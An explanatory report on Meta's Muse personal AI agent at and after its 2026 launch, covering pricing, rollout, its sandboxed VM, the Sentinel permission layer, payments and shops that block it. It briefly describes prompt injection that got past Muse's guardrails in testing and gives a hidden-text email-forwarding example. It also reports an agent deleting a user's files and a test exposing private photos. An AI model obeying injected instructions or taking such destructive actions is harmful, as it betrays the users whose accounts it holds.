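# What Meta's Muse agent could do at its September 2026 launch

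## What is Muse, and what did Meta launch in September 2026?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026. People write to Muse in a chat window, and it can open websites, fill in forms, send email, make bookings and pay for things for them. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so a job can continue after the user closes the app. Between September and early December, Meta extended the service to Canada, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

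### How an agent differs from a chatbot

An AI agent is software in which an AI model takes actions, such as clicking, sending or buying, as well as answering. A chatbot only answers, though both can run on the same language model, a program that has learned to read and write from a vast amount of text. An agent also has tools, such as a web browser or access to an email account, and it works in a loop. The model receives a goal, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action, until it reaches the goal or needs something from the user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email as an example. A chatbot helps to draft a message, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

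Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan and book a weekend by the sea for two in October for under $600. The chatbot replies with text. It may propose a town, name a few hotels and plan Saturday hour by hour, and if it can search the web, it may quote current room prices. The person still has to check the calendar, open the hotel's site, and enter two names and a card number. If the hotel is full, the person has to tell the chatbot and ask for another suggestion.

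Given the same sentence, Muse would first look for a free weekend in the user's calendar, if one is linked. It would then open a hotel's site in its own browser, enter the dates and read the results. If the hotel is full, it tries the next one. Once it finds a room within the budget, it fills in the guests' details and stops, because Meta designed Muse to get the user's consent before a purchase. If the user agrees, it pays. It can then add the trip to the calendar and write to the friend who is coming along, asking the user for consent again before sending the email. This is how the process is meant to work, inferred from the abilities listed in Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse*, rather than a record of an observed booking.

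The line between chatbots and agents has blurred, since OpenAI now offers an agent for office work under the ChatGPT name. But the difference matters most when something goes wrong, because an agent may have already paid for a bad hotel that a chatbot would only have recommended. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* describes how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to an email account, and it then deleted files from Yue's Mac. Meta's precautions with Muse include giving each user a separate virtual computer, called the Secure VM, and using a second system, Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or asks the user to decide.

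### Who could use it, and what it cost

At launch, Muse was open to people aged 18 and over in the United States. They could use it through an iPhone or Android app, at muse.ai, or in WhatsApp. Users could name their agent, give it an avatar and adjust how it communicated.

Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) listed these as Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100 a month. According to the technology site tbreak, both plans offered more usage at launch, but Meta described no separate set of abilities for subscribers. That changed somewhat on 12 November, when Meta released phone calls to paying users. The site also reported that starting on the free tier requires a payment card, because heavy use can move a person onto a paid plan. A meter in the app is meant to warn users before that happens.

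Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the "vast majority" of users should manage within the free tier, and that subscriptions from heavy users help to cover the cost of computing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the free allowance at up to 100 million tokens a week in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, published as Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. A token is the unit in which AI companies measure use, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* describes a writer's attempt to use up the allowance.

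Meta's prices for programmers allow a rough estimate of what the free weekly allowance of 100 million tokens is worth. M.G. Siegler, in *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report on Muse Code, Meta's separate coding agent. Its cheaper tier cost 20 cents per million output tokens (the tokens a model writes), less than a tenth of the ordinary price. The allowance would therefore be worth $20 a week at the cheaper rate and more than $200 at the ordinary rate. The real figure is probably a good deal lower, since an agent reads far more than it writes and AI companies generally charge less for reading. The allowance is still expensive to give away, and Heath pointed out that start-ups in the same market, such as Instinct and Town, have no other business to pay for it.

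Muse carries no ads, at least for now. Zuckerberg plans for Meta to eventually take "a very small cut" of the transactions Muse carries out, possibly from the businesses on the other side. He also expects Muse to save or earn its users more than it costs them, but no published figures supported this at launch.

### Muse, Muse Spark, Muse Code and Meta AI

Meta has given the Muse name to several things, so it is easy to credit one of them with what another can do.

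Muse is the agent, and Muse Spark is the AI model that ran it at launch, reading each request and deciding on the next step. The model is older than the agent and has other uses. When Meta (2026) announced a new line of smart glasses in June, it called Muse Spark the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division. Version 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before the agent. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), it went first to Muse Code and to Meta's API, which outside programmers use to build a model into their own software. Wang said at the time that the improvements would help with personal agents, so a good test score for Muse Spark 1.3 is relevant to Muse. But whether Muse can get through a particular shop's checkout also depends on the browser, the permissions and the shop.

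Muse Code is for programmers. Meta announced it in August 2026 with its own prices, and people use it in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Muse is a general-purpose agent for people who may never have seen a terminal, though it has one inside its virtual computer and can write small programs there during a task.

Meta also has an older assistant, Meta AI, which answers questions in its apps and on its glasses. Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark earlier in 2026, so for a time the chat assistant and the agent ran on the same family of models. Meta AI has its own subscriptions. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money With A Meta One* described a test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia of two plans under the brand Meta One, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month. The $19.99 plan is separate from Muse's Power plan, which costs almost the same.

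Two other models share the Muse name. Muse Voice Transcribe turns speech into text, and Muse Realtime Avatar, which Meta presented in late September, is for live video conversation.

### Before the launch

Meta called the project Hatch internally. The company had planned to release it in April but delayed it to do more work on security.

By then Zuckerberg had been talking for some time about "personal superintelligence", a term for very capable AI that works for an individual's own goals. His fullest statement was an essay of about 6,500 words, published on Meta's website on 10 August 2026. He wrote that everyone will have an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" on health, career, money, the home and hobbies. *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes passages in which Zuckerberg's agent monitors his sleep, watches his training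 sessions and gives feedback, plans recipes for weekend baking with his eight-year-old daughter, and orders the ingredients. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, called this "a dystopian view of a human future" and asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't or wouldn't want to do.

The essay is a poor guide to what Meta released four weeks later. Some of it carried over, and Zuckerberg told Sources about using Muse to organise baking projects and critique martial-arts training. But the essay gave smart glasses a large role, with people talking to their agent through them while staying "present in the moment", and Muse did not work on glasses at launch. Muse was a text thread backed by a browser. Wang called it an early but big step towards the larger goal, which seems reasonable.

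In the title of its launch post, Meta called Muse the "World's First Personal AI Agent Built for Everyone". The claim depends on the words "Built for Everyone", because the basic idea of a personal agent was not new. Google had unveiled Gemini Spark, an agent that drafts email, manages calendars and completes tasks, in May, and OpenAI's agent for office work followed in July. OpenClaw already did many of the same things as Muse for people willing to install and run it themselves. Zuckerberg's case for Muse was that billions of people are never going to buy a Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer, and configure an agent on it at home. After several days with Muse, Heath similarly called it "essentially OpenClaw for normies", with a serious focus on security. Meta could fairly claim to have added ease of use, protection and a generous free tier.

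### What has changed since

Muse has since expanded beyond the United States. It reached Canada first, on 18 September, ten days after the American launch, as Blake (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*. Mexico followed in early November. Muse works in Spanish there, and Meta named local companies it would work with, including the cinema chain Cinépolis and the delivery service Rappi. WhatsApp was still to come for Mexican users, according to Tribuna's *Meta lanza en México a Muse, su nuevo agente de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). British users had WhatsApp from the first day, 24 November, along with support for local retailers and travel services, as Levytam (2026) noted in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*.

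Muse launched in the EU on 7 December for adults on iOS, Android and the web, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). A week earlier, a European Commission spokesperson had confirmed that Meta had told the Commission of its plans. As the app was appearing in European stores, Vegvari (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* that Meta had not yet confirmed the full list of countries, the local prices or whether WhatsApp would work throughout the EU.

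Prices in the United States seem not to have changed. The tbreak article still lists $20 and $100, and its current version probably dates from November or later because it includes Mexico among Muse's markets.

Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). That is a lot for two months, but the figure doesn't show how many users came back after a first try or how many paid.

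| Stage | Date (2026) | What people could use, or what Meta announced |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8 September | United States, ages 18 and over; iOS, Android, muse.ai and WhatsApp; free tier, $20 and $100 plans |
| Later in September | 18 September | Canada; a Mac app, reported the same day |
| | During September | Phone calls, as a test |
| | 23–24 September | Meta Connect, the company's yearly conference: plans for Muse on AI glasses, and the Muse Realtime Avatar model |
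| By December | 5 November (reported) | Mexico, in Spanish, without WhatsApp at first |
| | 12 November | Phone calls for paying users |
| | 24 November | United Kingdom, including WhatsApp |
| | 7 December | European Union, on iOS, Android and the web |
| Promised at launch for later | "Coming soon" | AI glasses; Shop Pay as a second way to pay; support for the password manager 1Password |
| | By the end of the year | Confidential VM, a version of the virtual computer that Meta itself cannot look into |

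Details about the glasses have taken the longest to establish. They were "coming soon" on 8 September, and by the end of that month a demonstration had shown some of what they could do, such as adding items to a shopping list from a conversation. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), which announced the EU launch, still described the glasses as planned for "the coming months".

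## How does Muse carry out a task, and when does it ask first?

A message to Muse goes to the user's Secure VM (virtual machine). According to the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha's summary of a post by Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, each user's VM is an isolated Linux computer with its own browser, storage, processor and memory. Muse can start helper agents there for parts of a job and schedule work to run overnight. The VM also holds the user's data and login details, which other users' agents can't reach.

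David Singleton, a Meta engineering executive, told Wired that the company could technically look inside a Secure VM but that its policies don't allow it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). The policy seems looser in The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*, which says Meta can access data when needed to operate, secure or support the service. There is probably a general ban with exceptions for maintenance and security. The promised Confidential VM would prevent Meta from looking inside at all.

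### From the message to a plan

Suppose a parent asks Muse to fill in their daughter's school enrolment form, which is linked in an email from last week and due on Friday. Muse needs to find the email, open the form, see what information is needed, collect it, enter it and submit the form by Friday. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, reported that Muse makes its own plan after the user's request and does the job once the user has authorised it. The initial plan can't be final because Muse hasn't seen the form. If the form requires vaccination records, for example, Muse will have to find those too.

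Muse's results depend partly on how much detail the user gives at the start. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes telling Muse to search eBay twice a day for good deals on vintage electronics. The first list was disappointing because the items were in poor condition or not quite what Radochia collects. The lists became useful after Radochia asked for only new listings with a fixed "Buy It Now" price, for items new in the box or in excellent condition. The bad first attempt did no harm because Muse was only searching. On an enrolment form, a bad guess goes to the school, so the parent would do well to add an instruction such as "ask me about anything medical".

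### The direct route: connected services

To find the school's email, Muse can use a connected service, an account the user has linked to it. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* lists Google Workspace (which includes Gmail and Google Calendar), Ticketmaster, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health among the options, along with Meta's own apps. Muse reaches services like these through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A program that requests Friday's events from a calendar's API gets back a list with each event's title, start time and end time labelled. Muse doesn't have to work out which number on a crowded page is the date, and the labels usually stay the same when the company redesigns its website.

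This route works well for searching email. Radochia, who gets many messages from PR agencies, connected a Gmail account and had Muse look for the ones offering products to review. Muse found an important message that Radochia had missed. It also tracks whether Radochia has replied and what the agencies wrote back. Finding one school's email from last week should be easier.

Muse can also set up its own connection to a service that has a public API. It can only connect to what the other company makes available, so Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, was too generous when he told Engadget that Muse "isn't really limited in what it can do" because it can build its own software. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) summarises one writer's tests, including two failures of this kind. A repeat order of cookies timed to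 a menstrual cycle didn't work because period-tracking apps don't sync with Muse. Muse also couldn't read a Girl Scouts discussion in WhatsApp, even though people can talk to Muse there.

### The slower route: the browser

Few schools offer an API for enrolment, so Muse has to open the browser on its Secure VM and fill in the form much as the parent would. This is called computer use, in which an AI reads the screen, clicks and types. For each question, Muse has to find the right box, click on it, type the answer and look again to check that the text went in. A date picker or a drop-down menu can take several steps. A form with 30 questions might easily need 60 actions, whereas an API could take all the answers in a single request. Axios notes that the browser is visible to the user, so they can watch Muse work.

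An agent can be very good at clicking on things and still be fairly unreliable on long forms, because small error rates add up over that many steps. If Muse got each action right 99% of the time and never noticed its mistakes, it would finish a 60-action form without an error only about 55% of the time (0.99 to the power of 60). At 99.9% per action, that rises to 94%. These rates are made up for illustration, and in practice Muse can look at the page again and correct itself.

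Logins are probably the most common of the many obstacles that don't involve clicking. In the tests that The News International summarised, a Google login blocked Muse when the writer gave it a school signup form much like the one in this example. Muse also failed to renew a Girl Scouts membership because the payment page timed out. Muse may have been too slow, but the cause could equally have been a bad website.

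Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs, to keep out programs like Muse. If one stops Muse, the user may have to step in. Older automation scripts broke when a page's layout changed because they looked for buttons in fixed places. A model that reads the page can look for a button that has moved, but a new pop-up or an ambiguous label can still cause it to make mistakes.

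Some companies don't want agents on their sites, and a better model wouldn't change that. Downes (2026) noted in *Meta says its Muse AI agent can do things for you* that Amazon blocked Muse in September. According to Axios, the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

### Where the answers come from

Once the form is open, Muse can take some answers from its memory of earlier conversations and some from connected services, but it has to get the rest from the parent. The table shows how a careful agent would divide up a typical form. This division is inferred from the data Muse can reach, and Muse may not always follow it.

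| What the school asks for | Where Muse could find it | When it should stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's name, phone number and email address | Memory, or a linked email account | If it finds two different numbers |
| Home address | Memory, or recent delivery emails | If the sources disagree, for instance after a move |
| Child's full name and date of birth | An earlier conversation, or emails from the last school | If it has no clear source |
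| Allergies, medication, vaccinations | A doctor's letter in the parent's email | Always, even if it finds an answer |
| Emergency contacts and people who may collect the child | Only the parent can decide | Always |
| After-school club, school bus | The calendar may show which days matter | Always, because this is a choice |
| Consent to photographs, signature, declaration that the answers are true | Only the parent can give these | Always |

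The medical questions are the easiest to get wrong. Muse can connect to Apple Health, but the data there describes the parent, so an agent filling in "health conditions" could find an accurate record for the wrong person. An old email may also list an allergy that the child has since outgrown. Leaving the box blank is better than entering a wrong answer, because the school will notice a blank.

Published tests provide only limited evidence of how Muse handles this. When the same writer asked it to book an annual physical, Muse collected a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number, then failed at an insurance verification step, leaving the writer without an appointment. Muse had done better at turning an overflowing inbox into a daily digest and finding an unused subscription in card statements. Those jobs mostly involved reading. Muse failed more often when it had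 to get through another organisation's website, as it would to complete an enrolment form. This is a second-hand account of one writer's experience, so it can't support a success rate.

### Permissions and Sentinel

Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same virtual computer, must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet. If the user has already given a permission that covers the action, it goes ahead; otherwise, the user gets a notification and decides, as SiliconANGLE explains. Muse can't override Sentinel. Meta describes Sentinel's job as controlling what Muse may do, so a parent shouldn't rely on it to catch a wrong birthday that Muse has typed.

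Users see this system mainly as a set of choices about access. The most important choice is between read access, which lets Muse look at what is in an account, and write access, which lets it change or send something. For example, a person can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Read access is enough to find the school's link. If the school wants a reply by email, the parent can write it or give Muse permission to send email.

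According to Axios, people can also narrow a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. The parent might let Muse search the email account for this form only, or link the calendar but not the email account. If the school charges a $40 registration fee, the parent could permit that one payment. The parent could also have access end on Friday, because Muse has no reason to read the school's emails after the deadline.

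Emails and purchases still need approval at the time, and Radochia found that Muse stresses this where money is involved. (The payment itself goes through a one-time-use card number, so Muse doesn't handle the real card.)

Submitting an enrolment form sends a child's personal details to someone else and may be hard to undo, so it would be sensible for Muse to treat it as sensitive. But a form is neither an email nor a purchase, and Meta did not mention forms when it described approvals in its launch post. A parent who wants to check the answers first can say so in the original request: "Fill it in, but show me before you submit it."

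### How Muse logs in without seeing a password

If the school's website requires an account, Muse needs a way to sign in. Meta says that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Passwords, including any that the user types directly into Muse's browser, go into secure storage, where Muse can use them. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that the system uses surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults. A surrogate token is a stand-in that Muse can use to log in, and it doesn't contain the password.

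Muse can't reveal the password because the password is never in the text that Muse works from. A language model can repeat what it has read, so if the password were in that text, a mistake or a malicious web page might get Muse to reveal it.

Meta promised 1Password support at launch, and 1Password (2026) announced it about six weeks later, on 22 October. It introduced 1Password for Agents and named Muse among the first partners, along with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work. Nat Friedman, who leads AI product work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, welcomed having it "integrated directly into Muse". But on its product page at the time, 1Password described the Muse version as "rolling out over the coming days" and still offered a waitlist for people whose agent wasn't ready.

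With 1Password, signing in to the school's website would go like this:

1. Muse reaches the login page and asks 1Password for the login, using a unique digital key to prove which agent it is.
2. The parent gets a request on their own device, showing which login Muse wants and why. If several saved logins match, the parent can choose one.
3. If the parent approves, 1Password puts the password or one-time code straight into the login page.
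4. Once the website accepts it, 1Password removes the password from the page so that Muse can't read it or use it again.

Muse doesn't get access to the rest of the vault. The feature comes with 1Password's Individual and Family plans, and how often people have to approve a login may vary by agent.

It could help with a login like the one that blocked the school signup form if the missing Google password was the only problem, but not if Google refused a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer. Hiding the password also doesn't protect the account's contents. 1Password warns that an agent may be able to see information and take actions in an account after signing in. That information could include the daughter's grades, home address and medical notes, so the parent may want to consider what is in an account before approving the login.

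### Why Muse doesn't ask about everything

Muse asks before taking more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. If it asked before every action, the enrolment form would require about 60 approvals, most of them for steps like clicking on the postcode box. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start to approve by reflex, which would make the approvals of little use.

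Most people who have clicked through a cookie banner will find Meta's argument plausible, and there is some evidence for it from another agent. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approved 93% of its permission requests, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying attention to such requests. But if nearly all the requests were harmless, careful users would approve nearly all of them too. To show that people had stopped reading, we would need to know how many harmful requests they approved.

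Muse may also make a mistake in a step it doesn't ask about. Engadget quoted a post in which Meta told users that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects its safety systems to make them less frequent and less damaging. Before launch, an employee's test of Muse exposed private photos. Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Mathrubhumi reported that such attacks occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests, and The Rundown AI notes that Meta regards the problem as unsolved. This is a good reason to keep write access narrow. If hidden text on a web page tells Muse to forward the parent's emails to a stranger, Muse should still need permission to send anything.

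Approval also works only if the user checks the details. In the cookie order, Muse added same-day delivery fees that the writer didn't want. It caught the error itself before the order was cancelled, but a hurried user could easily have approved a total that included the fees. Similarly, a user couldn't catch mistakes in the school form if the approval screen showed only "Submit enrolment form?" without the answers. Meta's compromise of asking rarely, and only about things that matter, seems broadly right to me, but it depends on Meta correctly separating low-risk actions from sensitive ones.

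The user can check the steps that Muse took without asking in the audit trail, which lists what Muse has done and what it plans to do next. While the job is still running, the parent can see that Muse is about to submit the form and tell it to wait. Afterwards, the audit trail should help to show where a wrong answer came from. If the school has already received the form, the parent would have to contact the school to correct it. The parent can also disconnect the email account or reduce Muse's access to it at any time, which limits what Muse can do from then on.

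## How does Muse shop and pay?

Muse pays with Link, Stripe's payment wallet. Link gives Muse a card number that works for one purchase, so it can use an ordinary online checkout without having the user's real card number. Stripe introduced this version of the wallet earlier in 2026, and other agents, such as Grok Bot and Instinct, also use it.

### Buying an $80 kettle

Suppose someone wants an electric kettle with temperature control for about $80 (the prices here are invented). Before their first purchase, they have to connect Link to Muse by signing in, entering identification and payment details, and setting up a passkey, which lets a phone confirm who they are by fingerprint or face.

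Muse then looks through shops' websites in its own browser. It has to compare totals, because a $74 kettle with $15 delivery costs more than an $80 kettle with $5 delivery. It puts the $80 kettle in the basket, enters the address and reaches a total of $91, including delivery and $6 in tax.

At this point Muse needs the user's approval, so it sends Link a "spend request". According to Stripe's developer guide *Enable agents to spend*, the request must include the amount and a description, at least 100 characters long, of what the agent is buying and why. A breakdown into item, delivery and tax is optional, so how much the user can check depends partly on what Muse sends. Stripe says Muse users approve the total in the chat. Link also requires a fingerprint or face check for every purchase made through its agent wallet and doesn't accept a password instead. Presumably the request appears in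 the chat and the phone then asks for the fingerprint or face check.

Link's help page gives the deadline for answering a request as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. This may be because, according to the developer guide, the request lasts 30 minutes but an agent's software stops checking for an answer after 10 unless its developer has changed the setting. If the user misses the deadline, the card isn't charged and Muse can ask again.

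Once the user approves, Link places a hold for $91 on their usual card and gives Muse the one-time number to enter in the shop's card form. In the guide's example, the number expires after 12 hours. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and at those Muse can skip the card form and put a single token into the checkout page to fill in the payment details and both addresses. This should make mistakes less likely, since Muse has far fewer boxes to fill in.

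If the shop adds $6 for delivery at the last moment, Muse has to get approval for the new total of $97. A lower total needs no new approval. The shop has up to seven days to take the money, and the charge may appear on the statement as "LINK*" or "LNKAGNT*" followed by the shop's name. If Link has created a separate card, the user doesn't earn their own card's rewards, which would be about $1.80 on this order with a 2% cashback card.

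To return the kettle, the user follows the shop's own policy, including its deadline and any restocking fee. If the shop refunds the one-time card, Link has to pass the money on. Keeping the shop's confirmation is useful in case that takes a while.

All this depends on where the user opened their Link account. Link lists its agent wallet as available in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, but Stripe's developer guide mentions only American and Canadian customers.

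### What the shop, Stripe, Muse and Meta can see

Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), people who connect an agent authorise Link to give it, or the platform it runs on, their contact details, the names of their cards and the last four digits of each. Meta's statement that Muse can't see payment methods is true of the full card number, but not necessarily of these card details.

| Who | What they can see in the kettle order | What they can't see, or don't look at |
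|---|---|---|
| The shop | The kettle, the delivery address, an email address, and the one-time card number or Link payment | The real card number |
| Stripe | The real card, the amount, the shop and the description in the spend request; it may also process the user's instructions to the agent | The shop's own record of the order |
| Muse | Everything on the shop's pages, the user's contact and delivery details, and the last four digits of the card | The full number of the real card |
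| Meta | The data on the Secure VM, if it chose to look, and any order information that Stripe shares with it | Meta's policy generally bars it from looking inside the VM |

Meta also says Muse doesn't share conversations or data from the VM with Meta's advertising systems, so buying the kettle through Muse shouldn't in itself lead to kettle ads on Instagram. The shop may still pass its own sales data to advertisers, as many shops do.

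### What the purchase protections cover

Meta's launch post promised four free protections on eligible purchases and called Muse the first agent to have them. Three also come with other Link purchases. The fourth, for Muse purchases, is called a "return guarantee" by Meta and a "refund guarantee" by Link. The limits below are from Link's *What’s covered with protections*, and the deadlines are from its *When should I file my claim*.

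| Protection | How it might apply to the kettle | Most it pays per claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | The kettle breaks, or a thief takes it | $500 | 90 days |
| Price protection | The price falls to $65, so the user claims $15 | $500 | 90 days |
| No-fee returns | The shop charges $9 for return postage | $250 | 90 days |
| Refund guarantee | The shop refuses to take back an undamaged kettle | $1,000 | Set in the insurer's terms |

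The 90 days start at purchase or delivery, whichever comes first. The example for the refund guarantee is an inference. Credit card companies that offer this kind of cover usually pay when a shop won't accept a return, and Link's exclusion of damaged and defective items is consistent with that.

Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), a purchase's eligibility depends on the merchant and the goods. The buyer must live in the 50 states or Washington, D.C., and a purchase through Muse must also take place in the United States. A new kettle from an ordinary shop has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but Stripe doesn't guarantee it. A Link help page describes the protections as available wherever Muse is, but the terms date from 8 September, when Muse was available only in the United States, so Canadian users can't count on being covered.

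Link confirms by email that a purchase is covered, but only after the purchase succeeds. Anyone who chose to buy through Muse because of the protections therefore has to pay before getting that confirmation.

The cover is insurance for physical goods, provided by a company in the AIG group. Another firm, Cover Genius, handles the claims. If the insurer refuses to pay, Stripe owes the buyer nothing. Buyers whose claims succeed get a reimbursement, not a repair or a replacement. Deleting the Link account ends the cover except for claims already under way.

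The exclusions cover many everyday purchases. Link's *What's not covered for refund guarantee protection* lists consumables, perishable goods, tickets, software, and anything used or refurbished, as well as delivery charges and taxes, so a pizza or second-hand electronics from eBay wouldn't qualify. Price protection doesn't apply to clearance items, items advertised as "limited quantity", or advertised prices that are lower because of rebates or special offers. That could rule out many of the holiday sales in which a kettle is most likely to get cheaper.

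### Who pays if Muse buys the wrong thing?

Suppose Muse orders the version of the kettle without temperature control, and the user approves the $91 purchase without noticing. Under Stripe's terms, the user is responsible for the purchase "as if you had taken the action yourself". This applies even if the mistake came from a bug, a misreading of the instructions or a hallucination (something the model made up). The only exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side.

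If the spend request described the right kettle but Muse accidentally bought a different one, the user is still responsible. Link says that the approval covers only the amount, and that users remain responsible for this kind of mistake. This seems harsh to me, because even a careful user couldn't have caught it.

If the agent chose the wrong product, Link won't review a refund request and tells the user to contact the company behind the agent, in this case Meta. In its launch post, Meta doesn't offer refunds for Muse's mistakes. Link may refund up to $500 per transaction for other problems, such as a double charge, a charge without the user's biometric approval, or a charge made after the user disconnected the agent. The user has 120 days to request this refund.

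The best remedy for the plain kettle is to send it back. If the shop accepts it, no-fee returns may cover the postage, and the user loses some time and perhaps the original $5 delivery charge. If the shop refuses, the refund guarantee might pay back the $80, but not the $11 for delivery and tax. The user can also dispute the charge with their bank, but may well lose because they approved it.

The risk is much greater for goods that can't be returned. If Muse orders a cake with the wrong name on it, the shop has done nothing wrong, the insurance excludes perishable and personalised goods, and the user will probably bear the whole loss. For orders like that, it makes sense to check the basket before approving the price.

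### The PYMNTS test

In the days after the launch, the trade publication PYMNTS asked Muse to reorder six rolls of toilet paper on Amazon, order a pizza from Domino's and book a table through Resy. Muse didn't complete any of these errands, PYMNTS reported in *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help*.

When a PYMNTS tester used Muse to order toilet paper, the tester had to send their Amazon login through a secure link before Muse could look at past orders. Gmail and Google Calendar each required a separate connection. Muse sent payment through the payment service Link, but the checkout failed. Ordering the same toilet paper directly on Amazon took PYMNTS less than 30 seconds.

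PYMNTS blamed Muse's problems on logins, connections and checkout more than on the AI's reasoning, and compared Muse to an intern who needs detailed instructions and constant supervision. It didn't publish how long Muse spent on each errand or exactly where the pizza order and the reservation stalled.

The 30-second comparison is a little unfair because it presumably involved an Amazon account with an address and card already saved, while Muse was starting from nothing. People connect Gmail or Link once, so a tenth order should take much less effort than the first. Reordering toilet paper is also close to the worst case for an agent, because Amazon has spent decades making it quick. Muse has more to offer on a job like comparing kettles across eight shops. Still, all three checkouts failed, which is a bad result for errands this simple, even in such a small test.

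Later shopping tests are hard to find, so there's little public evidence on whether Muse became better at checkouts between October and December. The most useful other evidence is the cookie order described earlier, in which Muse got as far as adding same-day delivery fees that the user didn't want.

### Shops that don't allow agents

Amazon is the most important shop that keeps Muse out. It first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026), and on 20 September Amazon blocked Muse. Users who tried to shop there saw a pop-up saying that access by an "unauthorised AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to.

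Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would be using the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it seemed to capture customers' login details. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) also reports Meta's statement that Muse can't see logins or card details. Both companies could be right about logins, because Muse's secure storage holds the password but the model never reads it.

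The complaint about identification matches Amazon's existing rules, which require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that followed these rules could look up the price of a kettle but couldn't sign in to buy it.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, because it sells advertising in its store and an agent doesn't look at ads the way a person does. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon argued in a lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity that traffic from AI agents forces it to filter out false ad views before it can charge advertisers.

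That lawsuit is about Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in assistant that can shop. Amazon won a temporary ban on the assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). The judges reasoned that when a user tells the assistant to do something on Amazon, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. The case is continuing, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

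The ruling gives Meta only limited help. It makes it harder for Amazon to treat a shopping agent as a hacker, but it doesn't require Amazon to let one in, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later. Muse also differs from Comet, which people install on their own computers. Muse's browser runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so a court might find that Meta is the one visiting the store.

Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). eBay banned "buy-for-me" agents from 20 February and is building its own, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. Muse may therefore be able to find a bargain on eBay, but the user has to complete the purchase. Some restaurant platforms also forbid automated bookings. Smaller shops with no policy on agents may still block Muse, because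 the CAPTCHAs and bot detection they use to prevent fraud will often stop it too.

### Shop Pay

Shopify's software runs a very large number of online shops and, unlike Amazon, the company has reportedly agreed to let Muse pay in them with its checkout service, Shop Pay. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported the deal two days after Amazon's block. Meta promised this option at launch, but on 1 October *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* (Kitson, 2026) still described it as coming "soon". It is unclear whether it has arrived since.

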